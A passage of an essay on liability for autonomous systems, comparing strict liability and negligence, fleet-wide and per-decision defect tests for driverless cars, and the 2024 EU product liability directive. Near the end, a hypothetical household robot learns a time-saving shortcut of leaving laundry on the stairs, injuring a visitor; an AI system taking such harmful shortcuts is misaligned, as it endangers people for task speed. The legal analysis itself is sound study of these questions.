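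If the shop suffered all the harm and knew the risk, it would count the €50 as part of the price, and sales would be the same under each rule. But buyers seldom know the failure rate of a new system, and pedestrians have no say in the purchase. Strict liability also has a weakness, because it raises the price of the robot but not the cost of each trip, so a shop that has bought one has no reason to send it out less often.

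Strict liability also gives the manufacturer more reason to look for safer designs. Suppose that €2 million of research would reduce the cost of the backup sensor from €30 to €5. On 200,000 robots, the backup would then prevent €4 million of harm at a cost of €1 million, a net saving of €3 million that exceeds the cost of the research. A strictly liable manufacturer would do the research because it would keep the savings. A manufacturer under negligence already owes nothing for the remaining €50, so it would save nothing. It might even lose money, because a court that learned of the cheaper backup could start to require it. Customers might still favor the safer robot, but mainly for the harm it prevents to themselves.

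Negligence also requires courts to know figures like those in the table. If a court wrongly thought that the backup cost €15, it would demand one, and the manufacturer would spend €70 on precautions when €40 was enough. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know what any precaution costs. Buiten and colleagues consider this a practical reason to prefer strict liability where failures are rare and would hurt many people at once. An error in software shared by a whole fleet can cause such a failure.

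### Matching liability to control

Miriam Buiten, who studies law and economics at the University of St. Gallen, bases a proposal for product liability on the cheapest-avoider principle. The standard for each source of harm would depend on how much control the manufacturer and the user have over it and how well the user understands the risk. Manufacturers would be strictly liable for production flaws, which users cannot prevent, and for serious risks that users cannot easily recognise. For design, she prefers a standard closer to negligence, so that users still have a reason to be careful. Users would bear the cost of obvious dangers, wear and tear, and reckless misuse, but manufacturers would pay for misuse they could have foreseen and cheaply prevented.

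Autonomous systems complicate this scheme because manufacturers do not gain all the control that users lose. Buiten and colleagues argue that producers can control the performance of autonomous systems more than that of mechanical products, which may justify giving them more responsibility. They also say that autonomy may take control away from manufacturers. Both can be true, since manufacturers gain control after sale but lose some control over how the systems behave.

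When neither the manufacturer nor the user fully controls a system, Buiten would make them share the liability. This would encourage the manufacturer to test more before release and keep improving the system afterwards, and encourage the user to supervise systems that still need it. Even the user of a fully autonomous system chooses to use it and benefits from that choice, so Buiten thinks the user should bear some of the cost.

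In *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) made a similar case for keeping operators liable, and added that liability encourages them to install updates. Google and Vodafone supported the report but were not responsible for its contents. Even so, a company that develops AI systems gains if operators carry part of the cost.

The case for sharing the risk is convincing when the user is a business. A hospital that buys diagnostic software decides which patients it is used on, which doctors check the results and how much time they have. The case is weaker for a passenger in a driverless taxi, who decides only whether to get in. Some people do not even decide whether to use the system. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in the treatment.

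Splitting damages between the manufacturer and the operator can also make both less careful, as the 2022 paper's own analysis implies. Suppose that an accident would cost €1 million, and that its probability is 3% if both parties are careful but 5% if either is careless. Carelessness then adds €20,000 of expected harm, but if the law splits the damages equally, each party bears only €10,000 of that. An operator whose precautions cost €12,000 would skip them, even if the manufacturer's cost only €5,000 and the two together would therefore cost less than the harm they prevent.

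Buiten and colleagues suggest charging each party for the full increase in risk. Two of the five percentage points come from carelessness, so after an accident each would owe two-fifths of the damage, or €400,000. That would restore the incentive for both to be careful, but a court would need to know both probabilities, which they admit is difficult in practice. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that sharing the remaining risk between the injurer and the victim is not optimal either.

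Shared liability works better when each party is responsible for its own identifiable tasks than when a court divides every loss by percentages. An operator that ignored a safety update should pay for the resulting harm, as should a manufacturer that never issued one. If an accident happens even though everyone did their part, the manufacturer is usually the best party to bear the loss, because it can pay for research, change the software or withdraw the system. When one company both builds and operates the fleet, as Waymo does, there is little liability to divide.

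A common fund could also bear the risk. Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A fund would compensate victims reliably, but it would give manufacturers little reason to make their systems safer unless their contributions depended on their safety records.

### Could strict liability keep safer machines off the road?

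The main economic objection to strict liability is that it may discourage people from replacing a dangerous human activity with a safer machine. Suppose the delivery robot would replace a moped courier who causes €120 of harm over the same number of deliveries. The shop pays for half of that harm, and injured people bear the rest. If the robot and the courier otherwise cost the same, strict liability would make the shop pay €90 for the robot, compared with €60 for the courier. The shop would therefore keep the courier, even though society would be €30 better off with the robot. Under negligence, the robot would add only €40 to the shop's costs, so the shop would switch.

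Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, model this problem over time. A single company invests in the safety of a self-driving car, decides when to launch it and what to charge, and must by law pay a fixed share of the damage from every crash. They calibrate the model to the US market, where conventional cars cost about $34,800 and had 7.4 insurance claims a year per 100 cars, with average damage of about $39,200.

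In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of self-driving cars, giving the manufacturer a larger share of liability makes the cars safer in the long run but delays their development, because the company expects to sell fewer cars and so has less reason to invest early. If it has to pay more than 29% of the damage, it never develops the car. For the first eight years, the car is safest when the company has no liability at all. The strictest rule that still leads to a launch produces the safest car only after 20 years. Dawid and Muehlheusser conclude that, under strict liability, makers of self-driving cars should bear no more liability than makers of conventional cars do.

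Even with no liability, the company in the model invests in safety because buyers will pay less for a dangerous car. But it also launches early, when its cars have about 12 accidents a year per 100 cars, over 60% more than conventional ones. A well-chosen negligence standard does better. The company hurries to meet it because its liability then ends, although after that liability gives it no further reason to improve the car. By the model's formula, the best standard would allow a launch at about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars, which is still worse than human drivers.

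Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of safety research so that a threshold of this kind would exist, which means the 29% figure is not an estimate of what real manufacturers can bear. They also assume that the company has no competitors, so it sells too few cars even before the law adds to its costs. Finally, they assume that buyers know the car's accident rate. If buyers underestimated the danger, a company with no liability would face less pressure from them to make its cars safer.

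The model's assumption about updates matters even more here. It assumes that a car's accident rate depends on the company's safety knowledge at the time of sale, so later research improves only later cars. Real manufacturers can often update cars they have already sold, so each software improvement would reduce the compensation a strictly liable company had to pay for accidents involving any of its cars on the road. A company without liability would benefit mainly through its reputation. Because the model leaves out these updates, it probably understates how much liability would encourage safety research.

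The slowdown also depends on who pays for crashes now. Dawid and Muehlheusser assume that insurance and limited wealth lead people to ignore some of the damage their cars cause. Their figures imply that an owner counts only about $22,000 of the $39,200 in damage from an average crash. If buyers counted all the damage that the manufacturer did not pay for, changing the manufacturer's share would change the price of the car but not sales or safety. The slowdown thus comes from making manufacturers of self-driving cars pay for harm that owners of conventional cars can partly ignore. In the delivery example, a shop that had to pay the courier's full €120 would choose the robot under either rule.

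Evidence on how liability affects real companies is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make their products safer, and the same number said it had stopped them from introducing new ones. In later studies of health care, innovation fell after some reforms reduced liability, but greater liability for suppliers of medical implants strongly discouraged innovation.

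The objection is therefore fair when a system is safer than the people it replaces and those people do not pay for all the harm they cause. Even then, reducing the manufacturer's liability is a poor way to help, because injured pedestrians pay for the subsidy. Buiten and colleagues quote the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who says that shielding businesses from such costs amounts to subsidising dangerous activities. Governments could instead charge human drivers more of the cost of their crashes or subsidise safety research directly, which Dawid and Muehlheusser also suggest exploring.

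### Who pays and how safe the system must be

Less control over behaviour can make precautions less effective. If the delivery robot were harder to predict, the €40 sensor might cut the expected harm only from €100 to €70. The sensor would then cost more than the harm it would prevent, so a manufacturer liable only for negligence could leave it out and owe nothing, and pedestrians would bear the full €100. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would pay the €100. A negligence rule therefore leaves more of the harm with victims, who usually have no control at all, as the manufacturer's control decreases.

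Reduced control is a poor argument for excusing manufacturers from liability. A manufacturer that cannot prevent a particular mistake can still estimate how often such mistakes will happen, include their cost in the price, look for a better design or decide not to sell. Strict liability gives it a reason to take such steps. A fair exception would be harm that the user could have prevented more easily, for instance by installing an update.

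How safe a system must be is a separate question from who pays for the harm it causes. In the original example, the robot causes €50 of expected harm under either rule, and a regulator cannot use either rule to judge whether that is too much. A company could compensate every victim and still be wrong to sell a machine that injures people too often, which is the kind of failure Hindriks and Veluwenkamp call a control gap. It could also owe compensation to the few people hurt by an acceptably safe machine, even if it did nothing wrong in selling it.

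## Judging a single decision or the whole fleet

Under product liability law, a court has to find a defect before it can order a manufacturer to pay. Suppose a driverless taxi turns across the path of a cyclist and breaks her leg. Her lawyer will point out that any attentive driver would have waited. The manufacturer's lawyer will describe the millions of turns the same software has made without hurting anyone. Both lawyers can be right about the facts, and the court has to decide which facts matter for finding a defect.

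The problem hardly arises with human drivers. Someone who runs a red light after thirty years of perfect driving is still liable for the crash, because negligence depends on what the driver did that day. Product liability usually depends on the design, which all copies of the product share. The taxi's turn is both a piece of driving and a result of the design. At least one plaintiff has treated such a manoeuvre as driving. According to Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, a motorcyclist who sued General Motors in 2018 claimed that its self-driving car had itself driven negligently.

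### The same 100 crashes under three rules

Suppose human drivers would cause 400 injury crashes over 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet causes 100 over the same distance. Investigators find that a careful human would have avoided 30 of the 100. The other 70 are crashes such as skids on ice that no driver could have seen.

| Approach | Question for the court | Crashes that count as defects |
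|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide test | Is the fleet at least twice as safe as human drivers? | 0 |
| Human test for each decision | Would a careful human have avoided this crash? | 30 |
| Automatic liability | Did the system cause this crash? | 100 |

The careful human in the table resembles the careful and competent driver of British law, who is better than the average driver. Under automatic liability, a victim only has to show that the crash happened to prove a defect.

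The 400 crashes that human drivers would have had include the 70 unavoidable ones. If ordinary drivers would have avoided the fleet's other 30, the fleet has prevented 330 crashes and caused 30 new ones. That is a great improvement overall. But the people hurt in the 30 new crashes would have been safe with a human driver, and they know who they are, while nobody can identify the people the fleet has spared.

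### One driver in every car

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that courts should look at the fleet's record whatever the circumstances of the particular crash. His argument, as NYU Law explains it, starts from the fact that each car shares what it learns with the entire fleet, so the operating system is in effect the single driver of all the cars.

If testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, Geistfeld would treat the software's design as reasonably safe. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the car's yearly insurance premium. In the example, twice as safe means no more than 200 crashes, so the fleet passes easily.

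The zero in the table applies only if the software worked as intended in all 100 crashes. Geistfeld would still hold the manufacturer liable for broken hardware, programming errors, and a design that protects buyers at the expense of bystanders. If faulty brakes caused three of the crashes, the manufacturer would be liable for those three.

When someone has written a rule, a court can easily recognise a programming error by comparing what the program did with what the rule was meant to do. This is much harder with a trained network. If the network misjudges a cyclist's speed, there is no miswritten rule to point to, and the manufacturer can present the mistake as part of the fleet's normal performance. As manufacturers replace written rules with training, fewer mistakes will look like malfunctions, and more will be judged by the fleet's average performance.

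Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, also starts from the fact that identical algorithms operate the whole fleet. In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), he considers it inadequate to compare an algorithm with human drivers. Under the alternative he discusses, a "system-based" concept of defect, courts compare one algorithm with another. He sees a serious problem with this too, because only the best algorithm might pass. Ruth Janal, another legal scholar, has likewise proposed judging a system by its average performance.

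Like a negligence rule, a fleet-wide test gives a manufacturer little reason to improve a system that already passes, because the manufacturer would owe nothing whether the fleet caused 100 crashes or 60.

### A computer in a person's place

The leading proposal to judge the individual decision is Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), which compares three crane accidents. In the first, the operator picks the wrong spot and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, the crane tips over during normal use. In the third, a crane with no operator picks the wrong spot and drops the frame. The law now treats the third accident, like the second, as a product defect. Abbott thinks it has more in common with the first, because the computer is doing a job that a person could have done. *Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, also treats robots as replacements for a reasonable person's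 decisions and so places their accidents under fault-based liability.

Under Abbott's rule, the manufacturer must first prove that its system is probably safer on average than a person. If it can't, it remains strictly liable. If it can, a court decides whether the computer's act was negligent, regardless of how well the manufacturer designed the computer. The fleet in the example passes the first step because it has 100 crashes where people would have 400. The manufacturer is then liable for the 30 crashes that a careful human would have avoided.

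The rule is meant to speed up automation. Abbott imagines a human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer that causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, they cause 110 deaths between them. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer would reduce it to 20. So while many people still drive, getting them to switch can save more lives than making the computers safer. The calculation doesn't show whether a change in liability would persuade many of them to switch.

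Abbott also assumes that manufacturers now face a stricter standard than negligence, but in the injured cyclist's case Abbott's negligence rule could be the stricter one. Under the risk-utility test, she would have to identify a better algorithm, whereas under Abbott's rule she would only have to show that a careful driver would have waited.

The human test also treats victims alike whether the driver was a person or a computer. If a careless taxi driver had made the same turn, the cyclist could claim compensation. It would be odd for her to lose that claim because a computer was driving and its other turns that month had gone well.

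Abbott expects the human benchmark to be temporary. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. If a child ran into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph, and an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no human could have reacted in time. Courts would eventually hold computers to the same standard, for instance by comparing a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's.

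Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) notes in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* that several scholars had proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard, but none had worked out how to apply it. Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that reasonableness is generally compatible with self-learning algorithms, and proposes a standard that allows for the differences between human and machine decisions. Most of the problems with the simpler human test come from those differences.

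### Errors that people would not make

*The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wagner, 2022) recounts that in June 2022 the US road safety regulator ordered an investigation covering at least 830,000 Teslas, after a series of collisions with emergency vehicles standing on or beside the road. The investigation concerned Autopilot, driver-assistance software that a human has to supervise, so the software was not solely responsible for the crashes, although attentive people seldom drive into a parked fire engine with its lights flashing.

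Wagner objects to the human test because algorithms outperform people in many ways, but the accidents they still cause differ from those that people cannot avoid. This can make the test too harsh, because a court that considers only the collision with the fire engine will ignore hundreds of crashes that the same software prevented.

It can also make the test too lenient. A car with laser sensors should detect a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. If it doesn't, a court might excuse the failure because a careful human would not have seen the pedestrian either. Some of the 70 crashes that the human test excuses could be like this, and a manufacturer would have no reason to prevent them if that test were the only source of its liability.

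The two faults together can discourage a safety improvement. Suppose an update would prevent 20 of the 70 crashes that no human could avoid, but would cause five new ones that a careful human would avoid. Total crashes would fall from 100 to 85, but the number of defects under the human test would rise from 30 to 35. Under that test, a manufacturer minimising its liability would reject the update. Under automatic liability, the manufacturer would install the update because it would pay for 15 fewer crashes.

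### What a good average can hide

A fleet-wide test does not have this bias against unfamiliar errors, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 5 million of the 100 million miles are in heavy rain. Human drivers would cause 30 crashes in those miles, and the fleet causes 45. Over the other 95 million miles, humans would cause 370 and the fleet causes 55. The totals are still 400 and 100, so the fleet passes, even though it is one and a half times as dangerous as human drivers in heavy rain. If people drove the heavy-rain miles instead, the total would fall from 100 crashes to 85.

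Abbott discusses a similar case, a car that is ten times safer than a person on average but only half as safe in rain. The car's good average would satisfy Abbott's first step, so the manufacturer would avoid strict liability. Under the second step, the manufacturer would probably still be liable for crashes in the rain, because a careful human would have avoided many of them. Likewise, the supplier of diagnostic software that was better than doctors overall but worse at detecting lung cancer would probably be liable for missing a cancer that a doctor should have found.

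Abbott's other example is a car that is better than human drivers at avoiding most collisions but worse at avoiding white cars. Abbott accepts more collisions with white cars if there are fewer collisions in total and the harm is not disproportionate. That is easy to accept because people can choose the colour of their car. It would be much harder to accept if the software were worse at recognising wheelchair users, who would then bear extra risk so that everyone else could be safer.

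Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose loved ones were killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed a stricter rule in June 2026. Before full-scale deployment, automated vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any operating environment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, a newsletter article whose author contributed to the proposal, calls this the Gain and Guard Rule. The fleet in the example would fail both parts, since it is only four times safer overall and worse in the rain. But because the rule doesn't compare safety for different groups of victims, a fleet that was slightly worse at recognising wheelchair users everywhere could still pass if it was good enough at avoiding everyone else.

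Chance also matters more when the record is divided into smaller parts. If human drivers would cause an average of four crashes in a district, a fleet that was exactly as safe would cause five or more about 37% of the time. With 20 such districts, the fleet would almost certainly look worse than human drivers in at least one.

### When only the best machine passes

Courts could compare machines with one another instead of with humans, but they would then have to choose which machine to use as the standard. Abbott suggests the customary, average or safest technology, and the choice matters greatly to manufacturers.

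Suppose three companies each drive 100 million miles, and their fleets cause 60, 80 and 100 injury crashes. Human drivers would cause 400 over the same distance. If every fleet has to match the safest, only the first company passes, and the other two are liable for all their crashes. At an average of $100,000 per crash, the third company pays $10 million, or 10 cents a mile, and the first pays nothing. The third company's 40 extra crashes cost only $4 million, or 4 cents a mile, so the rule overstates the safety difference between the two companies by a factor of two and a half. Wagner worries about this effect on competition, because a company with a good but second-best algorithm would bear the full cost of its accidents while its rival bore none.

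Fewer companies would be at fault if the standard were the average technology, but a small difference in safety would still determine which ones pay everything. Under automatic liability, however, the first company would pay 6 cents a mile and the third 10, so the difference in what they pay would match the difference in harm.

Under a less drastic comparison, a company would be liable only for crashes that a better system would have avoided. This is close to the risk-utility test, and it requires a court to work out what another company's software would have done on the same street. The court might be able to do this by simulation, if the other company were willing to provide its software.

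### Who has the figures

A fleet-wide test depends on figures that an injured person rarely has. Abbott would let plaintiffs challenge a manufacturer's claim to be safer than people. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles, for example, and a plaintiff showed that its cars had caused one per 50 million, Tesla would again be strictly liable. But the plaintiff would need to know how far the whole fleet had driven and how many people it had killed, while the cyclist with the broken leg knows only about the one turn that injured them.

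A test of the individual decision suits her much better, because the car has probably recorded the turn and jurors know what a careful driver does at a junction. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, would make fault easier to establish by letting "the robot speak for itself", and disagrees with the common view that robots pose formidable problems for negligence law. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the type of accident. The doctrine fits a case like a taxi mounting the pavement on a clear day well, but is less useful when the crash looks like one a careful driver could have had.

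The simplest remedy for missing figures is to require the manufacturer to provide them. Abbott would make the manufacturer prove that its system is safer than people, so a company that keeps poor records, or hides them, would fail the first step. Abbott considers accepting a manufacturer's good-faith belief in its own figures, but rejects this because companies might then monitor their systems less carefully. Families for Safe Streets also wants mandatory, standardised reporting and independent investigation of serious incidents, according to Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026).

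Even complete figures can cover too few miles to show how safe a fleet is, especially when the measure is deaths. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, as in Abbott's calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was twice as safe. Civil courts usually ask only whether something is more likely than not, so they could accept weaker evidence.

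### Why less control favours judging the design

A manufacturer can respond to a legal standard only by changing what it controls. With a trained system, it can change how often the cars hit cyclists, but it cannot decide in advance how they will handle a particular cyclist. If courts treated every bad decision as a defect, they would find even the best system anyone could build defective many times a year, and its manufacturer would not learn from those findings what to do differently.

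With written rules, by contrast, one failure can be enough to expose a bad rule. A rule that allows the car to enter a junction on a red light is wrong on every street, and someone can correct it. Lerch (2023) argues in *All Agents Created Equal?* that manufacturers who write explicit rules may therefore face stricter safety standards than those who use machine learning, which only approximates the desired behaviour and for which the law may tolerate some inaccuracy.

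Taken too far, this would reward manufacturers for giving up control. A company could train a network to stop at red lights instead of writing a rule, and then ask the court to tolerate occasional mistakes. Lerch asks whether the law might require explicit rules where certain behaviour has to be guaranteed. It would make sense to tolerate errors only in tasks that no written rule could handle, such as judging whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Waymo's separate layer of hard limits shows that a manufacturer can combine training with rules. Abbott would ignore the programming method entirely because it makes no difference to the person the car runs over, but the method does affect what the manufacturer could have done to prevent the injury.

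Courts can judge a design by its rate of a particular type of failure, as well as by the fleet's overall average, and ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced that rate at acceptable cost. Suppose 12 of the 30 crashes that a careful human would have avoided were collisions with parked emergency vehicles, and simulation would have revealed the weakness before release. Those 12 crashes caused $1.2 million of harm, and retraining would have prevented them all for $800,000. The design was then defective in that respect, even though the fleet was four times safer than human drivers. If the other 18 crashes had nothing in common and no affordable change would have prevented them, they would not show a defect.

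This approach seems better than the three in the table for judging whether a manufacturer has built its system well enough. It detects the weakness with emergency vehicles, which the overall average hides, and it doesn't penalise an update that makes the fleet safer in an unfamiliar way. A single crash is still useful evidence because it can reveal a type of failure that nobody had looked for. A manufacturer's reduced control over individual decisions changes what courts should examine, but it doesn't justify accepting a higher failure rate.

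It also leaves 88 of the 100 crashes without a defect, and the people hurt in them still have medical bills. Abbott separates the test of fault from the question of who pays. Computers own nothing, so the manufacturer and others in the supply chain would pay for a computer's negligence. Janal's chapter *Extra-Contractual Liability for Wrongs Committed by Autonomous Systems* (2020) moves further from product liability, making the keeper and the operator of a system strictly liable for any wrong it commits. But if the fleet's average determines what counts as a wrong, none of the 100 crashes in the example qualifies, and nobody hurt in them would be compensated under strict liability for wrongs.

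Compensating everyone would require a legal rule that doesn't depend on finding a defect or a wrong, such as pure strict liability. At $100,000 per crash, that would cost the fleet 10 cents a mile.

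## What liability statutes say about control and expected safety

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Under the first EU directive on the subject, courts considered how much safety the public was entitled to expect when the manufacturer put the product into circulation, which is normally when it leaves the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer owed nothing if the defect had probably arisen later, or if nobody could have discovered it when the product went into circulation (the development risk defence).

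That line works better for a drill than for a machine that changes after it is sold. In its 2018 paper on emerging digital technologies, the European Commission was unsure how the rules applied to unintended autonomous behaviour. In a 2020 report on AI and robotics, it added that learning can alter a product's safety features, but left open how long the manufacturer should then remain liable and which changes the manufacturer should have foreseen.

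The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It extends manufacturers' liability to defects that arise after the sale, while they still control the product. Its numbered articles bind the member states. The recitals before them explain the articles' purpose and help judges interpret them, but cannot create rules by themselves.

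### Software and the people who make it

The 1985 Directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software sold on its own was a product. Article 4 of the new Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does anyone who makes a product for their own use. A company that builds driverless taxis and runs them itself therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that it never sold them.

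A digital service also counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. One example is a navigation system's traffic data. If that data showed a closed road as open and a car drove into the roadworks, the manufacturer could be liable for the data just as it would be for bad brakes. An internet connection is not part of the product, but a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

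Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developers work outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a robot and sells the robot is liable for the software's defects.

### Control means being able to send an update

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies part of the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, even if it never sends one.

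This definition concerns control after sale and does not require control over behaviour. A company that can send its robot new software therefore controls it in law, even if the company cannot predict what the robot will do next.

A manufacturer can be liable for another company's defective software if it agreed to that software being added to its product. Suppose a manufacturer presents a television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's developer. But a manufacturer does not agree to an addition merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

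Under the definition, a company could try to limit its liability by selling a robot that nobody can update. It would lose control at the sale and could again argue that the defect came later. This would be risky if the robot learns, because a court could find it defective from the start for lacking any way to correct what it learned.

It is also unclear when control ends for a company that stops supporting an old model but could still access it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to document their support periods and their decisions to end support, which suggests that the firm's lawyers expect disputes about this. The Directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm that a safety update would have prevented.

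### What makes a learning product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect (the consumer expectation test) or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, and the article now mentions any ability of the product to keep learning or gain new features after the sale. If the manufacturer kept control after the sale, judges consider when that control ended instead of when the product reached the market.

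The change of date could matter a great deal. Suppose a company sells a car in 2027 that detects cyclists as well as anyone could then expect, and by 2030 the public expects much better. If the car crashes in 2030, a court would apply the expectations of 2027 under the old rule, but could apply those of 2030 under the new one if the company can still update the car.

Article 7(3) limits this effect by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because the manufacturer later released an improved version. The second-best driving software would therefore not be defective for that reason alone, which answers much of Wagner's worry that only the best algorithm could meet the standard.

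According to the Directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Smart and colleagues would let developers meet part of their duty by telling buyers where a system becomes unreliable, but under the Directive such a warning would not be enough if the system was still less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

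The recitals also allow a court to find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The lawmakers had in mind products such as life-sustaining medical devices, because people expect them to be especially safe. The reasoning applies at least as well to a fleet of cars, since they all run the same software.

Article 7 does not settle whether a court should judge a single decision or the fleet's record. The public might be entitled to expect that a driverless taxi will never turn across a cyclist's path, or only that it will do so less often than human drivers.

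### Recital 32 and unexpected behaviour

The European Union's lawmakers addressed unpredictable products most directly in recital 32. They reasoned that the public legitimately expects software and algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

The recital bases responsibility on the design, because the company decided to sell a product that could learn things the company had not foreseen.

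The more convincing reading of the sentence is that the manufacturer of a defective product cannot excuse itself by proving that the product's behaviour surprised it. A literal reading would make the manufacturer pay for any unexpected behaviour that causes harm, which is close to pure strict liability. That is probably too broad, because the recital explains one of the circumstances in Article 7, and a court applying that article still has to find that the product was less safe than people may expect. A robot that swerves to avoid a toddler and knocks over a vase may have behaved unexpectedly and caused harm, but few people would call it unsafe.

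The recital applies less clearly to software that does not learn after release, since such software arguably does not "develop" any behaviour. But a manufacturer would gain little from arguing this, because it could not then also claim that the defect arose after the sale.

### The exemptions that remain

Article 11 still exempts a manufacturer that proves the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But the exemption no longer applies if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The exemption therefore gives manufacturers little protection for most autonomous systems that receive updates.

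The development risk defence is still available, even for software. It fails if the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone could have revealed the defect, so a company's own ignorance is not enough. The relevant knowledge may now include what is learned while the manufacturer still controls the product.

| | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold on its own | Disputed | A product |
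| Date for judging safety | When the product entered circulation | When control ended, if the manufacturer kept it after the sale |
| Defect that arises after the sale | Manufacturer exempt | Manufacturer liable if the cause is within its control |
| Knowledge that counts for the development risk defence | Knowledge when the product entered circulation | Knowledge at release or during the period of control |
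| Proof of a defect | Up to the victim | Up to the victim, with help from presumptions |

### Easier proof

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the new rules help them get the evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The company may also have to compile new documents and present them in a form that people outside the industry can understand.

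If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, for example by lacking a legally required data recorder. It also applies if the harm was caused by an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. A driverless taxi mounting an empty pavement on a clear day would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

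A further presumption seems particularly suited to trained systems. It applies when proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure because the case is technically complex, and the victim then only has to show that a defect is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of this complexity, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

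The cyclist whose leg the taxi broke would benefit from these rules. She could ask for the car's recording of the turn and, if the court considered it proportionate, the company's records of similar turns. If the evidence suggested a 60% chance that a software flaw caused the crash, she might lose without the presumption in a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption would let her win unless the company could rebut it. But it would not settle how many bad turns the public must accept, so the judge would still have to choose a standard of safety.

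### A robot that leaves laundry on the stairs

Suppose a company sells 50,000 household robots in March 2027. They tidy up, learn how to work faster in each home and receive updates over the internet. A year later, one has learned to save time by leaving laundry on the stairs while it fetches the next load. A visitor trips over the pile and breaks a hip.

Under the 1985 Directive, the company would argue that the robot did not have the habit when it left the factory. The visitor could reply that the robot already had the ability to acquire it, and the court would have to decide whether the defect was the habit or that ability. Under the 2024 Directive, the timing argument would not help the company, because the habit comes from software that the company can update and is therefore within its control. The visitor still has to prove a defect, but people can reasonably expect a household robot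 to keep the stairs clear, and recital 32 suggests that the company cannot excuse the habit by calling it unexpected.

The company could still try the development risk defence. If 30 other owners had reported the same habit by Christmas, the defence should fail because the company could have discovered the problem while it still had control. Even without those reports, the company would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger, since unwanted shortcuts are a familiar fault of trained systems.

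The case is harder if the company sent out an update in February that corrected the habit and the owner never installed it. The recitals exempt manufacturers from liability for a missing update that the owner failed to install. But the visitor could argue that the defect is the habit rather than the missing update, and that the habit came from the company's software. Under Article 13, a third party's failure does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the owner had tripped instead, the court could reduce or refuse compensation.

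Learning can also extend the period of liability. Victims normally have to sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, but a substantial modification makes the product legally new and restarts that period. According to the recitals, continuous learning can cause such a modification. Unless safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, increases or changes the danger, and was not in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment. If the laundry habit met that test, which is doubtful, the period would end in 2038 instead of 2037. A change the manufacturer had foreseen would not restart the period, so a manufacturer can be liable for longer because it failed to foresee a change.

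### Two clauses with more than one reading

Buiten pointed out that the clause on learning in the Commission's draft could either extend or limit the manufacturer's liability. A victim would argue that people who buy a learning robot expect it not to learn anything dangerous. A manufacturer would argue that everyone knows learners make mistakes, especially in a new home, so the public should expect less of a robot in its first weeks. Recital 32 in the final text supports the victim's argument. The manufacturer's argument may still have some force for small mistakes, such as putting socks in the wrong drawer, but those rarely injure anyone.

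The development risk defence raises a bigger problem because judges must first decide what the supposedly undiscoverable defect was. The defence would nearly always succeed if the defect were the particular decision to leave laundry on the stairs that afternoon, but it would usually fail if the defect were a tendency to create hazards while saving time, because tests can reveal that tendency.

The second reading fits the text better. Article 11 refers to a product's "defectiveness", which is a lasting property of the robot, while a decision is an event. The first reading would also exempt manufacturers from much of the liability that recital 32 is meant to preserve. However, a recital cannot remove a defence that an article grants, so a type of failure that nobody had ever seen could still qualify for it.

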